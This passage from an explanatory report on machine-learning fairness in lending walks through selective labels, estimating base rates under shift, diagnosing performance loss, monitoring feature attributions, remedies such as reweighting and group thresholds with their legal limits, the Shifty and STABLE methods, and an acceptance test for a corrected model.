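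The other problem, which researchers call selective labels, is that the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, however long it waits. The *Hidden Tails* dataset includes 53,367 loans that LendingClub issued in 2012, of which 8,644 defaulted. LendingClub rejected another 337,277 applications. Depending on how many of those applicants would have repaid, the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 2 to 89 percent.

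Suppose that 216 of the lender's 270 approved women and 224 of its 280 approved men repay. Both rates are 80 percent, so predictive parity holds. But the true-positive rate also depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. The women's rate is 1 if none of the 330 refused women would have repaid, and 216/546 = 0.40 if all of them would have. The men's rate could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1, so the women's rate minus the men's could range from −0.60 to 0.35.

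*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats such ranges as the proper starting point for an audit. Its method compares a model with alternatives under every admissible pattern of missing outcomes, using the same pattern for both sides of each comparison. Additional assumptions can narrow the ranges, but the conclusion then depends on those assumptions.

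One approach is to predict the missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a second model for this, because measures calculated only from approved applicants miss any disparity among the rejected. The predictions rely on the assumption that rejected applicants would have behaved like approved applicants with similar features. They are least reliable for groups in which the lender has approved hardly anyone, such as women who changed jobs recently. The gap in approval rates does not have this problem, because it does not depend on outcomes.

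The lender could also make loans to a random sample of the people its model refuses. If it lends to 50 of the 330 refused women and 30 repay, it can estimate that 60 percent of all the refused women would have repaid. The women's true-positive rate is then about 0.52, with a plausible range of 0.47 to 0.59. Without the sample, the range was 0.40 to 1, but narrowing it this way means making 20 loans that fail. The lender would need a similar sample of men to estimate the gap.

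### Estimating base rates before outcomes arrive

A lender may not want to wait a year for repayment records. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* proposes a method, TAP-GPPS, that needs only each new applicant's features and group, along with older records that include outcomes. The method assumes that the proportion of women who would repay may change, but that the features of women who would repay have the same distribution as before, as do the features of women who would default. It makes the same assumption about men.

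The method first estimates each group's new base rate. Suppose that two-thirds of the women in the training data repaid, and that the model approved 85 percent of those who repaid and 25 percent of those who defaulted. Under the assumption, these approval rates still hold, so

women's approval rate = 0.25 + 0.60 × base rate

This gives the training rate of 0.65. The live approval rate is 0.45, so the new base rate is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.60 = 0.33. Researchers call this black-box shift estimation, or BBSE. The same calculation corrected a group share for wrong labels.

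The other option is expectation-maximisation (EM), which uses the full scores. It starts with the old base rate and corrects every woman's score to fit it. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next estimate, and the process repeats until the estimate settles. With only two possible scores, one for approval and one for refusal, the estimates in this example would be 0.67, 0.55, 0.47, 0.42 and so on, eventually reaching 0.33. The researchers recommend EM for well-calibrated models and BBSE when the model may be wrong in other ways. The two gave nearly identical results in their experiments.

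The second stage corrects each score s, the predicted chance of repayment:

corrected score = w₁s / (w₀ + (w₁ − w₀)s)

Here w₁ is the new base rate divided by the old one, and w₀ is the same ratio for the default rate. For women, w₁ = 0.33/0.67 = 0.5 and w₀ = 0.67/0.33 = 2. A woman's score of 0.80 becomes 0.4/0.8 = 0.50 after correction.

In the third stage, the lender sets a threshold for each group so that approval rates are equal. It picks a target rate, such as 55 percent, and finds the threshold that produces that rate in each group. It repeats this for other targets and keeps the target with the lowest estimated error. In lending, separate thresholds for men and women may be illegal, but the first two stages are still useful for diagnosis. At the existing threshold, for example, the estimated error rate for women rises from 18 percent to 0.33 × 0.15 + 0.67 × 0.25 = 22 percent.

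The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on Adult, the census dataset.

| Data and new base rates | Approval gap before | Approval gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.106 | 0.020 | 0.827 | 0.810 |
| Adult, 0.15 and 0.40 | 0.189 | 0.013 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| Adult, 0.20 and 0.25 | 0.149 | 0.004 | 0.855 | 0.850 |

In the simulated data, about 500 new cases per group were enough to bring the approval gap below 0.05. But equalizing approval widened the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15.

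Correcting the scores contributed little to these results. When the researchers adjusted the thresholds without the correction, the simulated gap was 0.023, almost as low. The formula predicts this, because the correction never changes the order of scores within a group. Approving the top 55 percent of women therefore selects the same women with or without it.

In both tests, the researchers constructed the data so that the assumption held. For the lender, it could fail. Suppose the model misreads the career gaps of many of the new women, as in the earlier case of mothers returning to work, and these women repay as reliably as the others. The method would attribute their lower approval rate to a lower base rate and reduce their scores further.

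The lender could eventually catch this mistake by checking repayment records. If the base rate were 0.33, about 63 percent of approved women (0.33 × 0.85/0.45) should repay, or about 170 of the 270, but the records show that 216 did.

The method can also miss a real change. If women lose their jobs after applying, as in the earlier layoffs example, the estimated base rate stays at two-thirds no matter how many of them default.

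The lender can partly test the assumption by repeating the estimate at another threshold. Suppose that 60 percent of women who repaid and 10 percent of those who defaulted passed a stricter threshold in the training data. With a base rate of 0.33, about 27 percent of new female applicants should pass it. If 40 percent do, the assumption is wrong. A result near 27 percent would support the assumption but could not rule out job losses after the application. Selective labels are also a problem, because the approval rates of 85 and 25 percent come from past borrowers and may not hold for all applicants.

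### Features or their relation to repayment

A fixed model's approval rates can change only if applicants' features change. Its errors can also change because the same features now predict repayment less well. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on validating credit-risk models, bases its sequence of checks on the distinction between these two causes. New data about the relation between features and repayment will not help much if the problem is that the model now scores people who were rare in its training data.

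*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a change in error into these two causes. The lender can apply this method only to approved applicants because of selective labels. Suppose home ownership is the only relevant feature, and the default rate among approved women has risen from 13 percent in the training data to 20 percent now.

| Approved women | Owners' share | Owners' default rate | Renters' share | Renters' default rate | Overall default rate |
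|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5/6 | 12% | 1/6 | 18% | 13% |
| Live | 1/2 | 12% | 1/2 | 28% | 20% |

There are more renters than before, and they default more often than they used to. To separate the two changes, the method compares default rates from the two periods in a shared population, which gives the most weight to features that are common in both. This avoids comparisons where one period has no data. If p and q are the frequencies of a feature in the training and live data, its weight in the shared population is proportional to pq/(p + q). Here the shared population is 5/7 owners and 2/7 renters.

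With many features, nobody can calculate these frequencies directly, so the method trains a classifier to estimate from a record's features whether it is from the training or the live data. It weights each training record by the probability that it is live, and each live record by the probability that it is from training. With equal numbers of training and live records, a renter has a 75 percent chance of being live and an owner 37.5 percent. Weighting the training records by these probabilities gives the same shares as before, 5/7 owners and 2/7 renters. The method also adjusts for datasets of unequal size.

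The lender can then move from the old default rate to the new one in three steps:

| Change | Default rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Old features to shared features, old relation | 13.0% to 13.7% | 0.7 points |
| Old relation to new relation, shared features | 13.7% to 16.6% | 2.9 points |
| Shared features to new features, new relation | 16.6% to 20.0% | 3.4 points |

The first increase comes from a rise in difficult cases that were already common in the training data, and the third comes from cases that were rare or missing there. Cai and colleagues consider the boundary between these two groups of cases somewhat arbitrary, so the lender can add the two increases together. Changes in the features then account for 4.1 points, and a change in the relation between features and outcomes accounts for 2.9.

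A real lender would need far more data for such an analysis. With 270 approved women in the live data and 1,300 in the training data, the 7-point increase has a margin of error of about 5 points before anyone divides it into parts.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by creating changes with known causes. They trained an employment model on people aged 25 or under and applied it to all adults. The method correctly attributed the loss of accuracy to features that were rare in training, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 percent. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, more of the loss came from difficult cases that the data already included. Reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69 to 80 percent.

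A third test left education out of the data and moved a model from West Virginia to Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70 percent in West Virginia and 61 percent in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the features and the outcome. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 percent, so the unrecorded difference in education had looked like a change in that relation. A lender that gets the same result should first check whether its application form omits a relevant feature.

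*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses a simpler test for a changed relation between features and outcome. It trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones by their features, then adds the true outcome as another input. If the relation is the same in both periods, the outcome should not help. In a set of fraud records, it did not help in any later period, and accuracy had not dropped significantly either. The test does not estimate how much harm a changed relation does, but a lender could use it to decide whether the longer analysis is worthwhile.

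An average can also hide a subgroup with much larger losses. Singh and colleagues' method searches half of the data for the subgroup with the greatest loss, then uses the other half to test whether the loss is real. The user decides in advance the minimum subgroup size and loss that matter. When the researchers moved a model of health insurance coverage from Nebraska to Louisiana, accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. However, even with 8,000 simulated cases from each population, the test detected a changed relation in a subgroup only 56 percent of the time.

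Older methods go further and divide a loss of performance among individual causes. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) averages over the different orders in which the changes could be applied, as ShapShift does, and assigns none of the loss to a mechanism that stayed the same. According to Singh and colleagues, such methods require a known diagram of which features cause which others, and few lenders could draw one with confidence.

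Researchers can confuse the two causes even in their own simulations. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applicants whose age and income were initially unrelated. They then made older applicants poorer on average and reported that the original model lost both accuracy and fairness. They blame the new link between age and income, but they also changed the rule for who should get a loan so that age counted against an applicant. The original model gave age a weight of almost zero, while a model trained on the new data gave it −3.451, compared with 8.428 for income. The simulation can't show how much of the damage each change caused. About half the applicants were 40 or older both before and after, so an alarm on group shares would not have gone off.

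### What explanations can add

Some monitoring tools track the reasons for a model's predictions as well as the predictions. They often use SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the features. One applicant's income might raise her predicted chance of repayment by 10 percentage points, while her short employment history lowers it by 20.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares these contributions between the training data and the live inputs. A classifier predicts which dataset each set of contributions came from. If it does no better than chance, there is no detectable change. A change in a feature that the model ignores does not affect the contributions, so it should not cause an alarm.

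The same test can compare women with men. A model might approve 60 percent of each group but depend mainly on income for men and on length of employment for women, so the features' contributions would differ. If a lender finds that women's approvals have fallen, the contributions could suggest which features to examine first.

Mougan Navarro reports that contributions are a more sensitive sign of changed model behaviour than features or predictions alone, and *Explanation Shift* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. But detecting a change does not show harm, and *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that the researchers who developed this test say so. It adds that none of the studies it reviewed examined whether such an alarm comes before the model fails. The contributions depend only on the model and the features, so if women with the same features begin to default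 more often, the contributions will not change.

A simpler version of explanation monitoring can miss a large rise in false positives. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to age and race in the COMPAS records of American defendants. The false-positive rate rose from 37.8 to 70.4 percent in the protected group and from 10.2 to 36.2 percent in the privileged group. The gap grew by more than 6 percentage points, although the ratio of the two rates fell from 3.7 to 1.9. Age was not among the five most important features by SHAP before or after the change, so the harm could not be detected from this list.

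That result is evidence against monitoring only a ranking of the top features. Mougan Navarro's test compares the full distribution of contributions and might have detected the change. Zafar and colleagues combine several signals, including a test for changed features and a simple tree that imitates the model, and raise an alert if any one of them changes. Their system raised an alert in every experiment in their main comparison, but all of those experiments involved a change in the data, so they do not measure how often a lender would get a false alarm. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that combining signals may produce more false alarms.

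## Correcting the model and checking the correction

The lender has to choose a remedy that fits the cause it found. Retraining a model will not repair a broken web form, and lowering the threshold for women will not correct how a model treats career gaps.

| Cause found | Remedy | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix changed, and gaps are tolerable | No change to the model | Continued monitoring | A weakness in a small group stays hidden |
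| A data fault | Repair the field and rescore the applications | Reopening past decisions | Some applicants have already gone elsewhere |
| A large gap, cause still unknown | Human review or suspension | Staff time and delay | Loan officers have biases of their own |
| Too few records from a group | New records from that group | Time and some failed loans | New records repeat old labelling errors |
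| Enough records, in the wrong proportions | Reweighting | Less precise estimates | Error moves to another group |
| Features now predict repayment differently | Retraining on recent outcomes | Waiting for outcomes | The recent period was unusual |
| Scores too high or too low for one group | Recalibration by group | Needs the protected attribute for every decision | Too few outcomes to estimate from |
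| Unequal approval rates despite accurate scores | Group-specific thresholds | Legal risk and more wrong decisions | Base rates change again |

### Leaving the model alone or taking it out of use

If the approval gap is within tolerance and neither group's rate has moved, the lender should keep the model and record why. It should still watch groups with approval rates near 50 percent more closely, because Chen and colleagues found that fairness is potentially most sensitive for these groups under covariate shift. A group with a 95 percent approval rate has less room to rise.

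The alarm in the previous section was more serious because women's approval rate had fallen by 20 points and repayment records would take months to arrive. Until then, loan officers could review applications. Reviewing only women's applications would make women wait longer than men, which would be a new difference in treatment. The lender could instead send officers every application from someone with less than two years in the same job, which in that example would include 255 of the 330 women the model refused.

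At 50 applications a day, the rule would send officers about 15 applications from women, plus any from men with short employment. At half an hour each, the women's applications alone would take one officer's day. Officers should decide before they see the model's score, since they may otherwise agree with it by default. The lender should also calculate the officers' approval rates by group, because the model may have learned its bias from their earlier decisions.

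### New records and new weights

When a model was trained on too little data about a group, the best remedy is to collect new records, especially from the kind of people whose outcomes it predicts poorly. A lender whose model makes errors on women with career gaps needs repayment records from such women, and more records of women with unbroken careers would help less. Collecting these records takes time because the lender has to wait to see whether the borrowers repay.

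Reweighting uses the records the lender already has. It makes each record count more or less in training, so that the weighted data have the live mix:

weight = live share / training share

In the alarm example, women made up 20 percent of 10,000 training records and 60 percent of live applicants. Each woman's record gets a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3, and each man's record gets a weight of 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. The 2,000 women then count as 6,000 records and the 8,000 men as 4,000.

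The weighted data still contain only 2,000 women, so the lender has not learned anything new about them. A standard measure of what the weights cost is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

10,000² / (2,000 × 3² + 8,000 × 0.5²) = 5,000

A weighted average is therefore about as precise as an ordinary average of 5,000 records.

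The loss is much greater when a few records carry most of the weight. If only 20 of the 10,000 records came from women, each would need a weight of 300, and the effective sample size would be about 56. Changing one woman's outcome from repaid to default would lower the estimated repayment rate by 5 percentage points for women and by 3 points for all applicants. One typing error could greatly change a model trained on such data.

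A developer can cap the weights, but then the weighted data no longer match the live mix. With a cap of 10, the 20 women would make up about 5 percent of the weighted data instead of 60 percent. Reweighting cannot help if the training data contain no women.

Weighting by sex also corrects only for a change in the proportions of men and women. Here, the fraction of women with less than two years in the same job had grown from a sixth to half. This group was 3.3 percent of the training data and is 30 percent of live applicants, so it needs a weight of 9, while other women need 1.8. Weighting by sex alone would give the group a third of the influence it should have. With the separate weights, the effective sample size falls to about 2,900.

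No weights will help if people with the same features now repay at different rates than before. The lender then needs recent outcomes and must decide how far back to go. A model trained on only the last six months may learn from a temporary boom, as may have happened with Cook County's 2023 property values. Keeping some older records with lower weights is a reasonable compromise, but the lender should test the resulting model on a later period not used for training.

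### Recalibration and thresholds by group

In an earlier example, 66 percent of the men and 86 percent of the women with the same score repaid. Recalibrating by group would replace that score with 0.66 for men and 0.86 for women. This method needs enough outcomes from each group. If only 30 women had that score, the estimate of 86 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Recalibrating everyone together avoids this problem but can favour the larger group, as it did in one of the veterans' surgery models.

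Group-specific thresholds change who gets a loan without changing the scores. To raise women's approval rate from 45 percent to the men's 70, the lender would have to approve 150 more of the 600 women. The random sample in the previous section suggested that 60 percent of refused women would repay. If the scores rank these women correctly, at least 90 of the next 150 should repay and up to 60 would default. The defaults would cost the lender money and damage the credit records of the women who defaulted.

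Both remedies use the applicant's group when making a decision, which is often illegal. In the United States, Regulation B forbids lenders from considering sex or race when they evaluate creditworthiness, even with a good motive, apart from narrow exceptions. In employment, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

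Under European Union law, treating someone less favourably because of sex or race is also direct discrimination. In access to goods and services, treating men and women differently can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. In 2011, however, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exception that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women. EU law has no comparable general justification for treating people differently because of race. Member states may adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to sex or race, so a lender would have to check national law before relying on them.

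Article 4a of the AI Act does not remove these limits, because it does not expressly authorise different thresholds. Its deletion rule is also hard to reconcile with a threshold that depends on race, because applying one requires knowing the race of every new applicant.

If a lender uses group data only to weight the training records, the model still applies one rule to everyone. This usually carries less legal risk than applying different rules to different groups, though the lender should still get legal advice. The lender can also add a feature that explains the difference, such as the reason for a career gap, if the law allows the lender to ask for it.

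### Shifty: returning no model if the test fails

The remedies described so far are applied after an alarm. A developer who expects the demographic mix to change, but does not know how, can try to build a model in advance that will stay fair across a range of mixes. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* lists 26 methods for fairness under changing data, but only two address demographic shift alone.

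One of the two is Shifty, by Giguere and colleagues. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a fairness measure, the largest acceptable gap and a confidence level, and gives either the exact future shares or a range for each.
2. The program splits the training data into two parts.
3. It trains a candidate model on one part.
4. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's gap after the shift. If the future shares are uncertain, it uses the worst mix in the allowed range.
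5. If the bound is within the limit, the program returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no model.

The split matters because a model often looks fairer on the data it was trained on than on new data. Barrainkua and colleagues point out that one can use the second part of the data to test a candidate model from any training procedure.

The earlier example with two races shows how the bound works. The candidate approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women of race 1, and 50 percent of both sexes of race 2. If women make up a share w of each race, the gap in approval rates between the races is |0.1 − 0.2w|. The developer wants 95 percent confidence that the gap is no more than 0.05.

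| Test records per combination of race and sex | Allowed share of women | Largest estimated gap | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 to 60% | 0.02 | 0.042 | Model returned |
| 2,000 | 20 to 80% | 0.06 | 0.085 | No model |
| 500 | 40 to 60% | 0.02 | 0.064 | No model |

The upper bound here is the estimated gap plus 1.96 standard errors. The candidate in the second row could become unfair within the allowed range. The one in the third row is probably fair enough, but 500 records per combination are too few to show it. "No model" can therefore mean that the candidate is unfair, that the range is too wide or that the developer needs more data.

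Giguere and colleagues changed the mix of men and women in the Adult data after training and tested whether predictions were still fair by race. A method failed if it returned a model that broke the fairness limit in the new population. Shifty's models stayed fair after the shift, while existing methods sometimes failed. The paper reports failure rates only as graphs, so the other methods' exact figures are hard to compare.

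Besides a method's failure rate, a developer needs to know how often the method returns a model and how accurate those models are, because a program that never returned a model would have a failure rate of zero.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the experiments, which took 80 hours of computing, and published the raw results. They confirmed that Shifty reliably kept its fairness guarantee, but could not confirm the original claim that it does so without losing accuracy when it has enough data. Shifty and the other methods used different kinds of classifier and different optimisers, which made their accuracy hard to compare. The published code also supports only one optimiser, which needs more time and data than the usual ones, so Shifty is less flexible in practice than in theory. The title of a second replication, Agafonov,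 Matthijsse and colleagues (2023), in *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, begins with the prefix its journal uses for unsuccessful replications.

Another limitation is that Shifty selects a model but does not improve the data. *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023) compared it with a method that changes the training data before training a new model. Both improved on an ordinary fair-training method, but changing the data gave fairer results than Shifty at similar or higher accuracy, even though Shifty was given the exact makeup of the test data.

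### STABLE: mixing models trained for different populations

STABLE is the name that Taturyan and colleagues gave to their method for keeping the overall rate of favourable predictions near a chosen target.

The program randomly picks 30 possible shares for a group and trains one model for each, using the weights described above. It then estimates each model's overall rate at 60 shares. It looks for a mixture of models that keeps the overall rate close enough to the target at those 60 shares and has the lowest estimated error. The researchers usually set the target to the average prediction of an ordinary model.

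Mixing two models can cancel out opposite gaps between groups. Suppose one model approves 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, and another approves 45 percent of men and 55 percent of women. If the first has a weight of one third and the second two thirds, the mixture approves 50 percent of both groups. Its overall approval rate is 50 percent whatever the proportion of men and women.

If all the models favour men, no mixture of them can do this. The program can add a model that approves everyone and one that approves no one, but relying on them makes the result less accurate. In most experiments, the researchers therefore added 20 models trained on data with some outcomes deliberately reversed. This gave the program models with a wider range of gaps to choose from and prevented a collapse in accuracy on the Adult dataset. A lender using this method would have to explain to a regulator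 why part of its credit model learned from false repayment records.

The mixture outputs an average score, which the theory treats as a probability of a favourable prediction. The guarantee concerns the average score, so a lender that approves everyone above a fixed score would have to check its actual approval rates.

The weights also limit the method's guarantees. Taturyan and colleagues assume that neither group's training share is close to zero and that the future shares stay within a chosen range. If women are 20 percent of the training data and could become 95 percent of applicants, the largest weight is 4.75. If they are only 1 percent, the largest weight is 95, and a few women in the training data would determine much of the result.

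Here are the results of the researchers' test on Californian data and 11 other states, with demographic parity by race as the fairness measure.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between groups | Largest distance from target rate in any state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.751 | 0.122 | 0.032 |
| STABLE | 0.764 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| Limit on the gap during training | 0.760 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| Adjustment after training | 0.753 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
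| Shifty | 0.651 | 0.006 | 0.403 |

Shifty almost eliminated the gap but was 11 points less accurate than STABLE, and its overall rate was as much as 40 points from the target. The last column favours STABLE because only STABLE is designed to stay near the target. It is fairer to compare the methods on accuracy and the gap, and neither is better on both.

In this test, all methods had the same limit of 0.01 on the gap. STABLE's average gap in the other states was 0.052, probably in large part because the states differ in more than their racial mix. A guarantee for any racial mix does not cover such differences.

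The results on other data were mixed. On Adult, STABLE lost more accuracy than its competitors under a strict limit on demographic parity. Shifty's accuracy fell by up to 30 points there and was close to 50 percent on COMPAS. At some limits, Shifty returned no model in up to 5 of 10 runs, and the researchers left these runs out of the averages. This exclusion is fair when measuring the models a method returns, but a lender would also want to know that the method might not return one.

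The experiments measured fairness for the same attribute whose group proportions STABLE was designed to handle, so they do not show whether it would stay fair by race when the sex mix changes. Giguere and colleagues tested this for Shifty. A developer worried about it would need to test STABLE separately.

### Removing information about the group

Another popular method stops a model from encoding anything that reveals the applicant's sex, so that it cannot treat women differently because they are women. If a second classifier cannot predict sex from the model's internal numbers, those numbers have the same distribution for men and women, and so do the model's predictions. The method therefore enforces demographic parity, even when base rates differ.

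If men's base rate is 0.75 and women's is 0.50, a model that approves both groups at the same rate must make errors in at least one of them. At an approval rate of 0.60, for example, the model is wrong about at least 15 percent of men and at least 10 percent of women. At any shared approval rate, the two error rates add up to at least 0.25, the difference between the base rates.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* tested this on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. To create a large difference in base rates, the researchers removed half of the positive cases from one group. In the five data tables, this was the group with the lower base rate. The table below shows four of the seven results, before and after removing demographic information.

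| Dataset | Gap in favourable predictions | Equalized-odds gap | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | 0.30 to 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.90 to 0.71 |
| Adult | 0.40 to 0.04 | 0.28 to 0.40 | 0.89 to 0.79 |
| COMPAS | 0.21 to 0.02 | 0.15 to 0.11 | 0.71 to 0.64 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 0.15 to 0.01 | 0.10 to 0.05 | 0.84 to 0.83 |

On the Dutch data, the correction nearly eliminated the approval gap but made the error-rate gap six times as large. A team that checked only approval rates would have called the correction a success. The gap in positive predictive values also grew, from 0.27 to 0.63.

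The error-rate gap widened in four of the five tables but shrank on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks, so removing demographic information does not always create a new gap. However, the X-ray models still contained some of this information, since a second classifier could guess the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.62 (0.5 is chance). The researchers suspect that earlier studies reported benefits because their methods also failed to remove the information completely.

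The correction can also weaken when the data changes. The researchers trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. The gap in favourable predictions rose from 0.02 to 0.19, even though the models had not changed.

A less drastic version removes differences between men and women only among people with the same outcome. It aims for equalized odds. On the Dutch data, it reduced the error-rate gap to 0.03 with an AUC of 0.89, but the gap in favourable predictions was still 0.27. Such scores generally cannot be well calibrated for both groups when base rates differ. This method can also hide real differences. If women with a disease tend to have more severe cases than men, the same internal values may correspond to different degrees of illness for each sex.

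### An acceptance test for the new model

The Dutch result is a good reason to choose the measures before making the correction. Otherwise, almost any correction can look successful on some measure. The lender should name the gap it wants to reduce, the size it will accept and the harms it will not accept in exchange. For example:

- The approval gap between women and men must be no more than 5 percentage points.
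- Men's approval rate must not fall by more than 3 points.
- Defaults in the first six months must not rise by more than 2 points in either group.

The lender should then run the old and new models on the same recent applicants, whose records it did not use for the correction. The old model or a loan officer still makes the decisions. Suppose the next 1,000 applicants are again 60 percent women, and the old model approves each sex at the same rate as before.

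| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 250 | 240 |
| Only the new model approves | 110 | 8 |
| Only the old model approves | 20 | 40 |
| Both models refuse | 220 | 112 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

Women's approval rate rises from 45 to 60 percent, and men's falls from 70 to 62 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 2, which meets the first condition. But 8 points of that 23-point reduction come from refusing more men, so the new model fails the second condition. Narrowing a gap by making the better-off group worse off is called levelling down, and readers can't detect it from a report that gives only the gap.

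Using the same applicants for both models also makes the comparison more precise. The margin of error for the increase for women is about 3.5 points. It would have been about 5.6 points if the lender had used a different group of 600 women for each model.

Whether the men's lower rate is a mistake depends on whether the 40 men would have repaid. If the old model makes the decisions, these men will receive loans and the lender can see how many repay. If 32 do, the new model would have refused a group of men who repaid as often as the average approved applicant. The lender will not learn this about the 110 women whom only the new model approves, unless it lends to some of them as a trial. It therefore cannot check the third condition until it has made loans with the new model, perhaps for a small, randomly chosen fraction of applications at first.

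When the new model goes live, the group-share alarm needs a new baseline. If the lender reweighted the training data, that baseline is 60 percent women. The lender should also record the original share of 20 percent and the number of records, because reweighting did not give the model more women to learn from. It should also keep the old model, its threshold, and its approval and error rates by group. Without them, a lender that finds a gap a year later could not tell whether the gap is new or the correction never worked.

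The old baseline is also useful if the mix changes back. In the example of groups A and B, if B's share returns to 10 percent, the model retrained for 60 percent B has an average error of 5.8, compared with 1.8 for the original. A lender whose extra applicants came from a short advertising campaign may be better off keeping the original model if its errors for the smaller group are acceptable.

Harm can also appear in combinations of groups that nobody considered when designing the correction. In the two-race example, if all four combinations are equally common, women's overall approval rate is 45 percent and men's is 55. A correction that raises women's rate by 10 points in both races closes the overall gap. But in race 1, women are still 10 points behind men, and in race 2, men are now 10 points behind women. These gaps cancel out in the overall rates, so the lender would find them only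 by testing each combination.
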